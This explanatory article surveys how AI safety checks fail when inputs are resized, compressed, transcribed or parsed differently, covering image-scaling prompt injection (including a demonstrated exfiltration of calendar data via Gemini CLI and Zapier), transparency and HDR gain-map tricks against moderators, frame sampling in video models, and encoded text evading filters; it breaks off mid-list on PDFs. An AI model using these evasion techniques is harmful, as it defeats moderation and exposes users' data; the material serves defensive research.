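# Safety checks that fail when inputs are compressed, resized, transcribed or tokenised

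## How an input changes on its way to a model

Companies that offer an AI model to the public usually add checks, which are automatic steps that decide whether to let an input or an output through. A check can be, for example, a list of forbidden words or a guard model, which is a separate model trained to label prompts, media or answers as safe or unsafe. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), a study of errors in guard models, tests four that take images together with text. One is Meta's Llama-Guard-3-Vision, built on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. Another, LLaVA-Guard, was trained on about 5,500 human-labelled examples to recognise nine categories of risk.

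An input rarely reaches the check and the model in its original form. Software shrinks photographs, compresses recordings, turns speech into text and cuts text into pieces, and it may do so several times and in different places. The form that a reader (a check, a model or a person) receives is that reader's view of the input. A view mismatch occurs when the check receives a different view from the model or person it protects. Most mismatches do no harm, because engineers design these conversions to keep what people care about. A mismatch matters when the conversion removes, adds or rearranges what the check's verdict should depend on.

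### A voice note sent to a bank

Some Brazilian banks, for example, let customers transfer money by voice note. In November 2024, Itaú Unibanco announced a WhatsApp assistant that interprets text and audio messages and transfers up to R$200 a day through Pix, the central bank's instant payment system (*Inteligência Itaú (Itaú Intelligence)*, 2024). Nubank (2024) followed in December with transfers by audio, text or image, after two million customers had tried its WhatsApp version. According to Business Conversations' *Consumer AI Agent Tracker* (2026), Itaú gave 300,000 customers a newer assistant in its own app in July 2026, which also makes transfers by voice.

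The WhatsApp half of the path described here follows published documentation, and the bank half is an illustration of how such a system can work.

The phone first turns sound into numbers. It measures the microphone signal at regular intervals (sampling) and rounds each measurement to the nearest of a fixed set of levels (quantisation). With 16 bits per measurement, there are 65,536 levels. The rounding adds a faint noise that no later step can exactly undo.

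Next the phone compresses the recording with Opus, a lossy codec, which shrinks media by discarding detail. Opus can compress simple speech to 6 kilobits a second, while raw 16-bit sound at 48,000 samples a second needs 768. WhatsApp's *Audio messages* requires single-channel Opus for the voice messages that businesses send. Bird's *Receiving WhatsApp audio*, written for businesses that use Bird's messaging service, says that customers' voice notes arrive in the same format. WhatsApp can show a transcript of a voice note inside the app, but that transcript never reaches the business. Bird passes on only the sound, so a bank that wants a transcript has to produce its own.

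The bank's server may then convert the file to another format, because its speech software does not accept Opus or because its archive requires all recordings to be in the same format. This process of decoding media and encoding it again is called transcoding. The new codec follows different rules from Opus and discards further detail. Proust (2016) points out in *Additional WebRTC Audio Codecs for Interoperability* that two programs that use Opus can exchange audio without transcoding. One reason to support other codecs as well is to connect to the telephone network.

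The server then changes the sampling rate, here to 16,000 samples a second (16 kHz), a common rate for speech recognisers. Finally, the recording follows two paths. On one, speech recognition produces a transcript, which a text filter approves or rejects. On the other, an audio language model, which takes sound directly instead of a transcript, identifies the customer's request. Both paths convert their input into tokens, the units that a language model processes. For text, these are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, each with a number. For sound, an encoder turns short stretches of the recording into tokens or into lists of numbers that take their place.

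### A 9 kHz tone that turns up at 7 kHz

Resampling can add sounds to a recording that were not in the original. A sampled recording can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so *Definition of the Opus Audio Codec* (Valin, Vos and Terriberry, 2012) pairs a rate of 16 kHz with a bandwidth of 8 kHz. Before lowering the rate, software has to filter out any frequencies above the new limit. Otherwise, they appear in the recording as lower frequencies. This is an example of aliasing, in which sampling a signal too coarsely for its detail produces false patterns.

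Take a pure tone of 9 kHz, sampled 16,000 times a second without a filter. Sample number n has the value

cos(2π · 9000 · n / 16000) = cos(2πn − 2π · 7000 · n / 16000) = cos(2π · 7000 · n / 16000).

The last step works because n is a whole number, so 2πn is a whole number of turns, and because a cosine is the same for an angle and its negative. The right-hand side is a 7 kHz tone, which lies in the range that carries hissing consonants such as "s". The two tones produce identical samples, so no program that receives only the samples can determine which one was in the room. Any tone between 8 and 16 kHz likewise folds back to 16 kHz minus its frequency.

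The same recording of a 9 kHz tone can produce three different results. A decoder running at 48 kHz reproduces the tone at 9 kHz, provided the phone kept the full band. A decoder that filters properly and outputs 16 kHz audio produces silence. A careless program that keeps every third sample of the 48 kHz version, without filtering it first, produces a 7 kHz tone. The file doesn't have to be faulty for this to happen. Valin and colleagues let the sender and receiver choose their sampling rates independently so that any two devices can communicate, which means one Opus file has several correct decodings. Shrinking an image can cause the same aliasing, which image-scaling attacks exploit.

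### The chain of views

Here x is the original recording, and each conversion is a function: E is Opus encoding on the phone, K is the bank's transcoding, S is resampling, R is speech recognition, A is the encoder inside the audio language model, D is ordinary playback, and W is the transcriber in the WhatsApp app. A reader's view is the output after x has passed through every function on the way to that reader.

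| Reader | View of x | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|
| Person listening in the app | D(E(x)) | Sound, after one round of compression |
| Person reading the app's transcript | W(E(x)) | Words chosen by WhatsApp's transcriber |
| The bank's text filter | R(S(K(E(x)))) | Words chosen by the bank's recogniser |
| Audio language model | A(S(K(E(x)))) | Sound below 8 kHz, cut into tokens |

Each of the four readers has its own view of the input. For an input x, the check receives v_check(x) and the model receives v_model(x). The check fails when it approves v_check(x) but v_model(x) leads the model to do what the check is meant to prevent.

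If two recordings reach a check in identical form, the check must return the same verdict on both, however good it is, even if the model receives two different inputs. For example, the customer and a stranger can speak identical words and produce identical transcripts. No text filter can tell them apart from the transcript, however it was trained, although the audio language model receives two different voices. Lossy steps map many inputs to the same output by design. When such a step is applied only to the check's input, the fix has to change what the check receives.

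A check can fail in other ways too, and they call for other repairs. Four kinds of failure recur across images, sound and text:

- View mismatch: the check receives something different from what the model or person receives.
- Misreading: the check receives the same view as the model but cannot interpret it.
- Drift: ordinary processing, with no attacker involved, moves the inputs away from the data on which the check was trained.
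- Failed cleaning: the operator trusts a transformation to remove an attack, and the attack survives it.

### View mismatch is an old problem

A network intrusion detector searches copies of the network's traffic for signs of attack. The traffic travels in packets, which the receiving computer, the host, reassembles, and the detector has to predict how the host will do it. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) showed that this prediction can be wrong in two ways. In an insertion attack, the detector accepts a packet that the host rejects. For example, a detector that searches web requests for a particular string will miss it if the sender breaks the string up with characters that only the detector accepts. In an evasion attack, the host accepts a packet that the detector rejects, so the detector misses the packet's contents.

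A stricter detector accepts fewer stray packets, which makes insertion harder, but it also rejects more packets that some host will accept, so tuning does not remove both problems. The correct reading of a message can also depend on the host. When two overlapping fragments disagreed, Windows NT 4.0 kept the older data, while Linux in some cases preferred the newer, so the same fragments could produce different messages on different machines. Ptacek and Newsham call such a case ambiguous because the detector cannot resolve it without outside information, such as which operating system the host runs. They tested four of the most popular products, and all four were vulnerable to every class of attack they tried. A check on voice notes has the same problem if it lacks the sampling rate at which the model's decoder runs.

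Software developers know a simpler version of this problem, in which the check comes too early. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, has listed it since 2006 as "validate before canonicalize". Canonicalisation means converting equivalent forms of an input to one standard form. *CWE-180* gives the example of a program that should open files only in a folder called /safe_dir/. The program checks that the requested path begins with that name before working out where the path leads. The path "/safe_dir/../" passes the check but leads out of the folder, because the two dots mean "go up one level". The fix is to decode and canonicalise the input before validating it, and never to decode it twice, because a second decoding can bring back something dangerous after the check.

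That rule applies only partly to AI systems. The operating system can compute a file path's one canonical form, but a recording has no canonical form to compute. Two good speech recognisers may transcribe the same mumbled sentence differently. The nearest equivalent is to check the data that the model itself will receive, which raises questions of cost and of [where to place the check](#where-to-place-checks-and-how-to-test-them).

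In a chain of AI components, each stage tends to accept the previous stage's output without checking it. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, calls this trust inheritance. In one of his scenarios, a phone app photographs a document and extracts its text by OCR (optical character recognition, which turns text in an image into characters). A tampered version of the app adds a hidden line to the extracted text. A language model later in the chain treats the line as an internal instruction because it arrived by a trusted route. A filter on the original input cannot catch the line, because the app adds it after the filter has run, and each component's log looks normal on its own.

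Accidental errors pass through in the same way. If the bank's recogniser turns "fifteen" into "fifty", the text filter accepts either sum, and the payment step receives the number with no sign that it might be wrong. Schwarz recommends that every stage treat its input as untrusted, repeat the safety checks after each conversion and record where each piece of text came from. The reasoning is sound, but it rests more on architecture than on measurement. Schwarz reports no failure rate for trust inheritance itself, and his experiments used only text, as a stand-in for the output of an OCR or speech stage.

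### Failures that remain when the views match

Giving the check exactly what the model receives removes the mismatch, but it doesn't help if the check cannot make sense of that input. *COMIC* (2026) describes a picture that shows mostly harmless classroom material, with a request to complete a phrase written in it. A check that judges the picture and request as a whole finds nothing wrong with either, but the model acts on one small part of the picture, and the harm appears only when the request is combined with that part. *COMIC* therefore proposes judging each requested operation together with its specific target before the model answers. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) similarly distinguishes between whether content is unsafe, which existing guard models assess, and whether an image is unsafe under a particular request.

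Encoded text can cause either a misreading or a view mismatch, depending on what decodes it. Base64 is a standard way of writing any data as plain letters, digits and a few symbols. Schwarz gave a harmless sentence in Base64 to three commercial models from 2025, a hundred times each, presented as a riddle. The models recovered the sentence in 299 of the 300 trials. They also went beyond the decoding they had been asked for in 35, 8 and 24 trials. When he presented the same text as code to analyse, none of them did so in 300 trials. He put no separate filter in front of the models, so the figures describe only how the models handle Base64, which a word list cannot read at all. If the model does the decoding, the filter had the right view but misread it, and the operator needs a check that can decode. If a separate program decodes the text after the filter has run, the failure is a view mismatch,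 and moving the filter after the decoding step is enough.

Ordinary processing can make a safety check fail even when nobody is trying to evade it. Suppose a bank uses a cloned-voice detector that was trained on clean studio recordings, but the voice notes it receives have been through Opus, a second codec and a resampler. The codecs add noise and erase faint traces that the detector may have relied on. WhatsApp accepts five audio formats, including the mobile telephony codec AMR, so even a single channel delivers recordings that have been processed in quite different ways. As a result, the bank can accept fakes and turn away real customers. Moving the detector earlier in the chain helps only if a cleaner copy is available there. Otherwise the operator has to train and test it on recordings that have been through the same processing.

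Failed cleaning usually involves an adversarial example, an input altered slightly by optimisation to make a model err. The attacker looks for a change d to an input x that is too small for a person to notice but makes the model give a wrong answer on x + d. The target can be the guard model itself, which can be made to pass unsafe content or flag safe content. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* uses such inputs to make guard models flag safe content as unsafe, which at a bank would mean blocking legitimate payments.

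Lossy compression may well stop an attacker who ignored the codec, but one who expects it can search for a change d that still misleads the model after compression. The codec T discards what people do not notice, and d was designed to go unnoticed, so T(x + d) may come out nearly the same as T(x). However, T has to keep enough of the signal for speech to stay intelligible, and the model may be sensitive to something in the part that T keeps. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack, and a serious test of a cleaning step has to include one.

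Cleaning an input can work as intended without making it safe. Schwarz also tested text whose harmful instructions were interspersed with invisible characters. Stripping such characters is sensible because the filter and the model then receive the same text. But the instructions remained, and the models often went on to produce the dangerous commands in plain form.

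## Downscaling images and sampling video frames

A phone photo has millions of pixels, and many image models accept only a small, fixed number. VGG19, an older object-recognition network that researchers still use in tests, takes 224 by 224 pixels, or about fifty thousand. Software therefore shrinks most pictures before a check or a model receives them. Some standard shrinking methods discard nearly all of the original pixels, so whoever made the picture can control what the smaller version shows.

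### How a resizing method computes a pixel

Take a picture of 1,792 by 1,792 pixels that has to become 224 by 224, an eightfold reduction on each side. Each pixel of the small picture stands for a block of 64 pixels (8 by 8) in the large one. As Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, explain, all the common methods share one procedure. The software centres a window on a point in the original, multiplies each pixel in the window by a weight and adds up the results. For a single row of pixels,

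d(p) = Σ w(βp − u) · s(u), summed over all u,

where s(u) is the brightness of pixel u in the original, d(p) is the brightness of pixel p in the small version, β is the scaling ratio (8 here) and w gives the weights, which are zero outside the window. The software treats rows and columns in turn, so a window σ pixels wide takes in σ × σ pixels of the picture.

| Method | What it does | Pixels read per block of 64 |
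|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | Copies the pixel closest to the point | 1 (1.6%) |
| Bilinear | Averages the closest 2 by 2 pixels, with more weight on nearer ones | 4 (6.25%) |
| Bicubic | Fits a smooth curve through the closest 4 by 4 pixels | 16 (25%) |
| Area averaging | Adds up the whole block and divides by 64 | 64 (100%) |

The first three rows assume that the software does no anti-aliasing, meaning it does not smooth the picture before sampling it. At most σ²/β² of the pixels then affect the downscaled image. Doubling the scaling ratio β cuts this limit to a quarter, and whoever makes the picture can raise β by making the picture larger.

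The figure for bicubic resizing makes the method look better than it is, because four of the 64 pixels still decide most of the result. When the sampling point falls in the middle of the block, the usual bicubic weights give the four central pixels a combined weight of about 127%, and the other twelve pixels used have a combined weight of about −27%.

Suppose the block is part of a white page, with every pixel at the maximum brightness of 255, and an attacker turns one pixel black. If nearest-neighbour resizing reads that pixel, the small picture gets a black pixel, while a person looking at the original sees white paper with a speck. Under area averaging, the same speck lowers the result from 255 to 251, which still looks white. To make the averaged pixel black, the attacker has to blacken all 64, and then the person sees black too. In general, shifting the average by D levels requires changes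 totalling 64 × D levels across the block. The eye also blends neighbouring pixels at a normal viewing distance, so averaging brings the model's input closer to what the person sees.

Libraries can read different pixels for the same scaling method. In the versions that Quiring and colleagues inspected, OpenCV and TensorFlow kept the window at a fixed width, whereas Pillow widened it in proportion to the downscaling ratio for every method except nearest-neighbour. For the eightfold reduction, Pillow's bilinear window is 16 pixels wide and overlaps neighbouring windows. A check built on Pillow and a model fed by OpenCV can therefore receive different pictures from the same file, even though both are set to "bilinear, 224 by 224".

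### From hidden pictures to hidden instructions

Xiao and colleagues published the first image-scaling attack in 2019. The attacker looks for the smallest change to a picture that makes its shrunken version match a second picture of the attacker's choice. For example, a cat at full size can become a dog at 224 pixels. The model correctly labels the dog it receives, whereas an adversarial example makes the model mislabel its input. The attacker therefore has to know the resizing method and the target size but nothing about the model.

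A year later Quiring and colleagues traced the attack to aliasing. The altered pixels form a pattern that exactly matches the sampling grid. When they tested the attack on pairs of photographs, the shrunken image got the attacker's label in nearly every case, with every library, but the attack also has to escape notice at full size. Most of the 36 people in their user study missed the hidden picture when the attack targeted OpenCV or TensorFlow and the scaling ratio was above five. Participants always spotted it with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, because the wider window had forced the attacker to alter too many pixels. Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, said that nobody had reported a real attack, according to idw's *Computer Scientists at TU Braunschweig Develop Defence Against Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020).

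Fooling a vision-language model can do more harm than making a classifier return a wrong label, because the model takes images and text together, can read words in a picture and may have access to a user's accounts. An attacker can now hide written instructions in an image. This is a form of prompt injection, in which instructions are placed inside content that the model was only meant to process.

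In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits showed such attacks working on commercial products. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* lists Google's command-line assistant Gemini CLI, its developer console Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's AI agent. The researchers first sent each system test patterns to work out how it resized images, then made attack images for that resizing method.

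The most serious demonstration used Gemini CLI connected to Zapier, a service that lets a model operate other apps. A user uploaded a harmless-looking picture. The shrunken version contained instructions, and the model followed them, sending data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The attack also relied on the default configuration for Zapier's server, which approved every tool call without asking the user. A confirmation step would have given the user a chance to stop the email. Gemini CLI showed no preview, and Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture while the model received the small one.

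Trail of Bits demonstrated that the attack worked on these products but did not publish success rates. Zeeshan and Satti (2025) tried to measure one in *Chameleon*. Their program alters a picture, sends it to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores the reply and uses the score to choose the next alteration. The abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%, against 32.1% for non-adaptive attacks. The results section reports 87 successes in 100 trials with one search method and 91 with another, and gives no results for non-adaptive attacks.

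*Chameleon* deserves little weight for other reasons too. It covers one model and 20 images. It reports an average of 23 search rounds per success for the first method but only about 12 calls to the model per trial, although every round needs a call. Success rates ranged only from 86% to 92% across resizing methods, which is odd because the attack should depend on exactly which pixels each method reads. Zeeshan and Satti report no control in which Gemini received the altered images at full size, so the alterations alone may have confused it.

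### Text that appears only at 64 pixels

In a later, more careful study, *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) also hide written instructions in pictures, but they use an image generator to work the letters into a busy texture, such as foliage, woven fabric or reptile scales. The texture masks the letters at full size, but shrinking the image smooths the texture away and leaves the broad shapes of the letters.

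The test set paired 30 hidden instructions with 10 scenes, giving 300 cases. Zhao and colleagues finalised the pictures before showing them to any of the four target models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash. Each model had to describe the picture and report any text in it, once at 512 by 512 pixels and once after shrinking. A fifth model, which had no access to the picture, compared the answers with the hidden instruction. An attack counted as a success only if the target missed the instruction at 512 pixels and recovered it from the smaller version.

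At 64 by 64 pixels, the average success rate was 58.75%. The best existing image generator tested for comparison reached 41.08%. The test was then repeated with the same pictures at larger sizes.

| Size after shrinking | Average success | Individual models |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% | 54.33% to 62.67% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% | 7.0% to 30.7% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% | at most 10.7% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% | at most 10.7% |

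These figures measure whether a model can read text when asked to look for it. They don't show whether a person would overlook the letters at full size, because Zhao and colleagues tested no human viewers. They also don't show whether a model would obey the text. To test that, the researchers put the pictures on web pages and had two models browse them as agents. Gemini-3-Flash noticed the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases, up from a baseline of 37.33%, and GPT-4o in 30.33%, up from 12.67%. But the agents took an action that served the attacker in only 4.00% and 3.67% of cases, against baselines of 2.33% and 1.67%. If each agent saw all 300 pictures, that is five more actions for Gemini-3-Flash and six more for GPT-4o.

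Few real services would deliberately give a model pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, since even VGG19 takes 224 by 224. Thumbnails are more likely to be that small, and the risk then depends on whether the safety check runs before or after downscaling. If the check runs on the full picture but the model receives the thumbnail, the hidden text can reach the model unchecked. If the check runs on the thumbnail and the model receives the full picture, the text appears only in the check's input, where the only harm is a possible false alarm.

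The older scaling attack can still work at 224 pixels. It depends on skipped pixels, so it can produce a clear picture at any target size as long as the original is much larger and the software does not smooth it first. The products that Trail of Bits tested were vulnerable to this kind of attack. The new attack works without skipped pixels but requires a drastic loss of detail.

Loss of detail can also defeat a check without any trick. In the eightfold reduction, letters 16 pixels high shrink to 2 pixels, and no resizing method can keep them legible. If a guard model takes 224 by 224 pixels while the main model examines the picture at full size, small print reaches only the main model. Anti-aliasing makes the small picture more faithful, but the guard model still can't read it. (Checks on [text inside images](#text-inside-images-ocr-filters-and-models-that-read-pixels) have further problems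 of their own.)

### Defences against scaling attacks

The simplest fix is to limit the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking them, as Trail of Bits recommends. If an image must be shrunk, the resampling window has to be at least as wide as the scaling ratio, or the software will skip pixels. A fixed bilinear window is two pixels wide, so it allows a twofold reduction at most, and even then the pixels at its edge get little weight. Strict upload limits are inconvenient for someone sending a photo of a bill, so the app may have to shrink the photo on the phone. That is safe enough if the app shows the user the result and the server doesn't resize it again.

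Trail of Bits also wants users to see a preview of the exact image the model receives, including in command-line tools. This doesn't help when an agent collects images from web pages by itself, because no person sees the preview. That is one reason the company considers confirmation before sensitive tool calls the stronger defence.

Anti-aliased resizing removes the weakness that the classic attack exploits. When Quiring and colleagues attacked area averaging with methods designed for it, they always produced the intended small image, but they overwrote so much of the original that the deception failed. Averaging takes longer than copying single pixels and can blur details that the model needs. As an alternative, Quiring and colleagues proposed a filter that replaces each pixel the resizer will read with the median of its neighbours. The filter stopped every standard attack and nearly always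 restored the correct label. An attacker has to alter around half of the pixels in the neighbourhood to get past it, and most people in a second user study noticed the changes.

These defences assume that the attacker wants to hide a whole second picture. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) instead hid an adversarial example in the pixels that most affect the resized image, which takes much smaller changes. Under four of five defences, including the median filter, this combined attack still did better than the same attack on the model alone. Only a filter that picks a random neighbouring pixel instead of the median removed the advantage. Securing the resizer does not secure the model behind it, and testing the resizer alone will not show whether the model is still vulnerable.

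An operator may want to detect an attack as well as block it. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, compared two families of detectors. The first searches the picture's frequency spectrum for peaks, which appear because the altered pixels sit at regular intervals. A defender who knows the original and target sizes can calculate where those peaks should be. The second works on the pixels directly. It may shrink the picture, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original, or clean the pixels that the resizer reads and measure how much the picture changes.

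When the attacker replaced the entire downscaled image, the best frequency detector classified every picture correctly and the best pixel detector reached 99.8% accuracy. An earlier frequency detector, which counted peaks wherever they occurred, did no better than chance, partly because objects such as radiator grilles also produce peaks. When the attack altered only a small patch, the best accuracy fell to 89.8%.

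An adaptive attack reversed the ranking by adding decoy peaks, which brought the previously perfect detector down to between 50% and 62% while almost all of the pictures still fooled the classifier. The pixel detectors should be harder to evade, since enlarging a picture can't hide what shrinking it has revealed. But Quiring, Müller and Rieck ran no new adaptive attacks on those detectors, relying instead on this reasoning and the filter tests from 2020. They recommend using both families of detectors together.

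These defences were not designed for letters hidden in texture. When Zhao and colleagues applied area averaging to 100 of their pictures, the attack's success rate fell only from 68% to 67%. Three other filters and random masking did no better. Area averaging has little effect because the message is in the average brightness of large areas, which it preserves.

Their own detector, ScaleGuard, has a model read the text in ten views of a picture, one at 512 pixels and nine smaller (three sizes, each made with three resizing methods). It rejects the picture if the small views agree on text that is missing from the large one. On 70 attack pictures, ScaleGuard reduced successful attacks from 43 (61.4%) to 17 (24.3%). Zhao and colleagues then retrained their generator on pictures it had failed to reject. On 40 new cases, the retrained attack succeeded 42.5% of the time without ScaleGuard and 15.0%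 with it.

That is a real reduction, but a quarter of the original attacks still got through, and the adaptive attack had only one round of retraining. ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 harmless pictures in the main test, but with a sample of that size the true false-alarm rate could still be about 4%, which would be a nuisance on a busy service. Ten readings per picture also take a lot of computation, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure the delay. An operator who knows the size at which the model receives images can run the check on that one view instead, which takes less computation. ScaleGuard makes more sense when the sizes are unknown, for example because another company runs the model.

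### Frame sampling is resizing in time

A two-minute video at 30 frames a second has 3,600 frames. Many video models take only 16 or 32 of them, evenly spaced, because processing them all would take too much computation. With 16 frames, including the first and the last, the gaps are eight seconds long and the model receives 0.4% of the frames. This is nearest-neighbour resizing along the time axis, and *EchoPrune* (2026), which presents a method for making video models more efficient, describes the result as aliasing.

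The remedy for images works poorly for video. Averaging the 240 frames in a gap would make a short scene as faint as a single speck averaged into a block of pixels. *EchoPrune* keeps more frames and discards the parts of each one that repeat an earlier frame, so the model covers more of the video with the same amount of computation.

When a video model serves as a moderator, it checks only sampled frames, so viewers see more of the video than the model does. If the samples are G seconds apart, a randomly placed clip of length L, shorter than G, falls entirely between them with probability 1 − L/G. For example, a clip half as long as the gap goes unsampled half the time.

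Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, measured how often this produces a wrong answer. They inserted violent, criminal or pornographic clips into ordinary videos and asked five open models whether the video contained such material. The clips were easy for a viewer to see and about half as long as the gaps in the two-minute example. Each model answered no in at least 93% of cases, and the highest rate was 100%.

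Sampling alone cannot explain rates that high. By the formula above, it should have picked up a frame from roughly half of the clips in a two-minute video, so the models must often have received a frame of the clip and still answered no. Cao and colleagues confirmed this by putting the harmful material in every frame, either in a corner or as a transparent layer over the whole picture. Average omission rates were still between 71% and 100%. Some of the correct answers were also doubtful. When asked when the crime took place in a video lasting less than three minutes, one model gave a time more than 100 minutes in.

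Two of the failures from the previous section occur together here. Unsampled frames are a view mismatch, and frames that the model receives but fails to use are a misreading. Cao and colleagues attribute the misreading to video models compressing each frame into a small number of tokens, and to language models giving too little weight to the image encoder's output. In their test, the encoder alone recognised harmful videos considerably better than the complete model did.

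Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, tested whether filters that clean adversarial examples out of images could help. They applied eleven such filters to videos that had already fooled one of five models, so any detection counted as a recovery. In most of the 825 combinations of filter, model, attack and type of content, the recovery rate was in single digits or zero. The choice of filter explained 3.1% of the variation in the results, and the choice of model explained 25.4%. This is expected because a filter that runs after sampling cannot restore a frame that was never sampled, and cannot affect what the model later discards.

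Models also miss short events even when nobody is trying to hide them. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 questions that each depend on a brief moment, such as an animal's sudden movement or a button flashing on a screen. In a timed sample, 88% of the events lasted a second or less. The best of 34 models, Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 39.6% of the questions correctly. Denser sampling improved some models' scores, so missing frames caused some of the errors. But models also failed many questions that human reviewers could answer from the same frames the model had received.

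A moderation service can catch shorter clips by sampling frames more often. Evenly spaced frames catch every clip longer than the spacing, so getting at least one frame of anything lasting over a second takes about 120 frames for a two-minute video instead of 16. The service doesn't have to send them all through a video model. Cao and colleagues suggest running an image model on individual frames first, since image models usually compress each picture less, although they warn that the extra computation may make this impractical. An image model would also be more likely to detect material in a corner of the frame, which denser sampling doesn't help reveal.

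## Files that show different content to different software

Resizing and frame sampling discard part of an input, but a view mismatch can also arise when nothing is lost. Some files hold more than one version of their content, and different programs may read different versions. An attacker can exploit this if they know which version the check reads and which one reaches the person or model behind it.

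### Transparent pixels

Formats such as PNG can store four numbers per pixel: the amounts of red, green and blue, and an alpha value for how opaque the pixel is. To display the picture, software blends it with whatever lies behind it:

displayed = a · c + (1 − a) · b,

where c is the stored colour, b is the background and a is the alpha value, from 0 (transparent) to 1 (opaque). Let 0 stand for black and 1 for white. On a white page, a stored black pixel with an alpha of 0.5 appears mid-grey, and with an alpha of 0 it disappears. A program that ignores alpha gets black both times. Xia and Chen (2025), in *AlphaDog*, give the example of a picture of 5 by 5 pixels that shows a K on a white page, although its stored colours form a Z.

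Xia and Chen examined 80 open-source vision models and 20 cloud services and found that 98 of the 100 dropped the alpha channel. OpenCV does so by default, and programmers who use other libraries usually keep only the three colour channels. The exceptions were Google's Bard and Cloud Vision, which blended the picture with a plain background. Xia and Chen report an attack success rate of 100%, but the count of systems that drop the channel is more informative, because success was almost guaranteed once each model received a clear picture to label. In a small user study, all 20 participants recognised the displayed picture and noticed nothing odd.

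The attack works only on greyscale pictures or grey areas, because one alpha value applies to all three colours of a pixel and can change how light the pixel looks but cannot turn red into blue. On a white page, blending can only lighten a pixel, so the stored picture has to be darker than the displayed one. The result also depends on the background. Browsers generally use white, while Windows 10 Photos and Preview on the Mac use grey, so two people can see different pictures in the same file.

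*Transparency Attacks* (2024) had already described the flaw in PNG files, and *Can You Trust What You See* (2025) extended it to video, where the attack works only if the player keeps the alpha channel and the detector drops it. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (2026), Shen, Gong and colleagues built such files from 100 sexual images and tested current systems on them. Eight of nine vision-language models caught every file, which suggests that their software now blends the picture before the model receives it. Five of six commercial moderation services caught none. Google's Cloud Vision was among those five, although Xia and Chen had found that it blended in a background. Operators should therefore test for themselves how a service handles transparency.

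### HDR photographs

Many phones can display highlights brighter than the white of an ordinary web page, which is known as high dynamic range (HDR). To keep such photos usable on older devices, Android Developers' *Ultra HDR Image Format v1.1* puts two images into one JPEG file. The first is a standard picture that any program can open. The second is a gain map, which records how much to brighten or darken each pixel. Older software ignores the map, while an HDR viewer computes a new picture from both:

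H(x) = (S(x) + o₁) · 2^(w · g(x)) − o₂

- S(x) is the brightness of pixel x in the standard picture, on a linear scale from 0 to 1.
- g(x) is the gain from the map, counted in doublings: 1 doubles the brightness and −1 halves it.
- w is a weight from 0 to 1, which depends on how far the screen can currently go beyond ordinary white.
- o₁ and o₂ are small offsets, 1/64 by default. Without o₁, a black pixel would stay black whatever the gain.
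- H(x) is the brightness that the viewer displays.

For example, a pixel with a brightness of 0.25 and a gain of 2 displays at about 1.05, roughly four times as bright, on a screen that applies the full gain (w = 1). It displays at about 0.52 when w = 0.5 and stays at 0.25 when w = 0. The screen's brightness setting and the light in the room both affect w, so even one phone can show several versions of the same file.

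A camera computes the gain map from a single scene, so the two pictures normally differ only in brightness. But the viewer applies any map in the file, and the formula doesn't require the result to resemble the standard picture. A map can also hold separate gains for red, green and blue, so this method isn't limited to greyscale as the alpha trick is.

Mismatches can also arise by accident. According to Android Developers' *Edit Ultra HDR images*, standard editing methods keep the original brightness information when someone changes a photo's content. If a user paints a plain grey box over a bright window, an HDR screen may still show the outline of the window inside the box.

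Shen and colleagues turned this into an attack called DRJanus. They chose 100 sexual images that all six moderation services flagged when given them directly, and built files that each contained a harmless standard picture and one of the sexual images as the HDR version. None of the six services flagged any of the files, nor did any of the nine vision-language models, which included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. When the researchers exported the HDR versions as ordinary images, all fifteen systems flagged all 100, so the systems could recognise the content but had not received it from the original files.

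The researchers also tested five AI agents on 120 cases in each of two settings. In the first setting, a user asked the agent to publish a newsletter or update a catalogue using only images suitable for a general audience. Three agents published the harmful image every time, Claude Code did so in 98.33% of cases, and DeepSeek Harness, an agent from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 31.67%. In the second setting, the user saw the correct information, such as an email address, while the agent read an altered version in the standard picture. The attack succeeded in 95% of cases against DeepSeek Harness and in every case against the other four agents.

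Many of the agents checked their work, but usually by examining the standard picture again. Claude Code avoided two attacks because the files were suspiciously large and it inspected the gain map. DeepSeek Harness did better by repeatedly reassessing images and inspecting their metadata, but it took an average of 7.8 minutes per publishing task, while the others took about one. Asking an agent to be careful is therefore a slow and unreliable substitute for decoding the file properly.

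The attack works only if the gain map survives delivery and the recipient's viewer supports HDR. A platform that discards the map or converts uploads to standard pictures prevents the attack, and a person with an older screen sees only the harmless picture. Both conditions are becoming more common as phones, browsers and social networks adopt HDR. One major social media platform, which Shen and colleagues do not name, confirmed the flaw, rated it high severity and paid a bounty.

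### The text behind a PDF page

A PDF contains instructions for drawing a page, and extracting its text is a separate process. To draw a letter, the program looks up a character code in a font and paints the shape it finds. To extract the letter, it looks up the same code in a different table, which PDF's designers added to support search and screen readers. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) explains that the PDF standard does not require the two results to agree.

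They found 25 ways in which the results can differ, in four groups:

- Replacement: the file declares that a visible word stands for some other text.
- Hidden text: the words are white on white, transparent, covered or off the page, but extraction still returns them.
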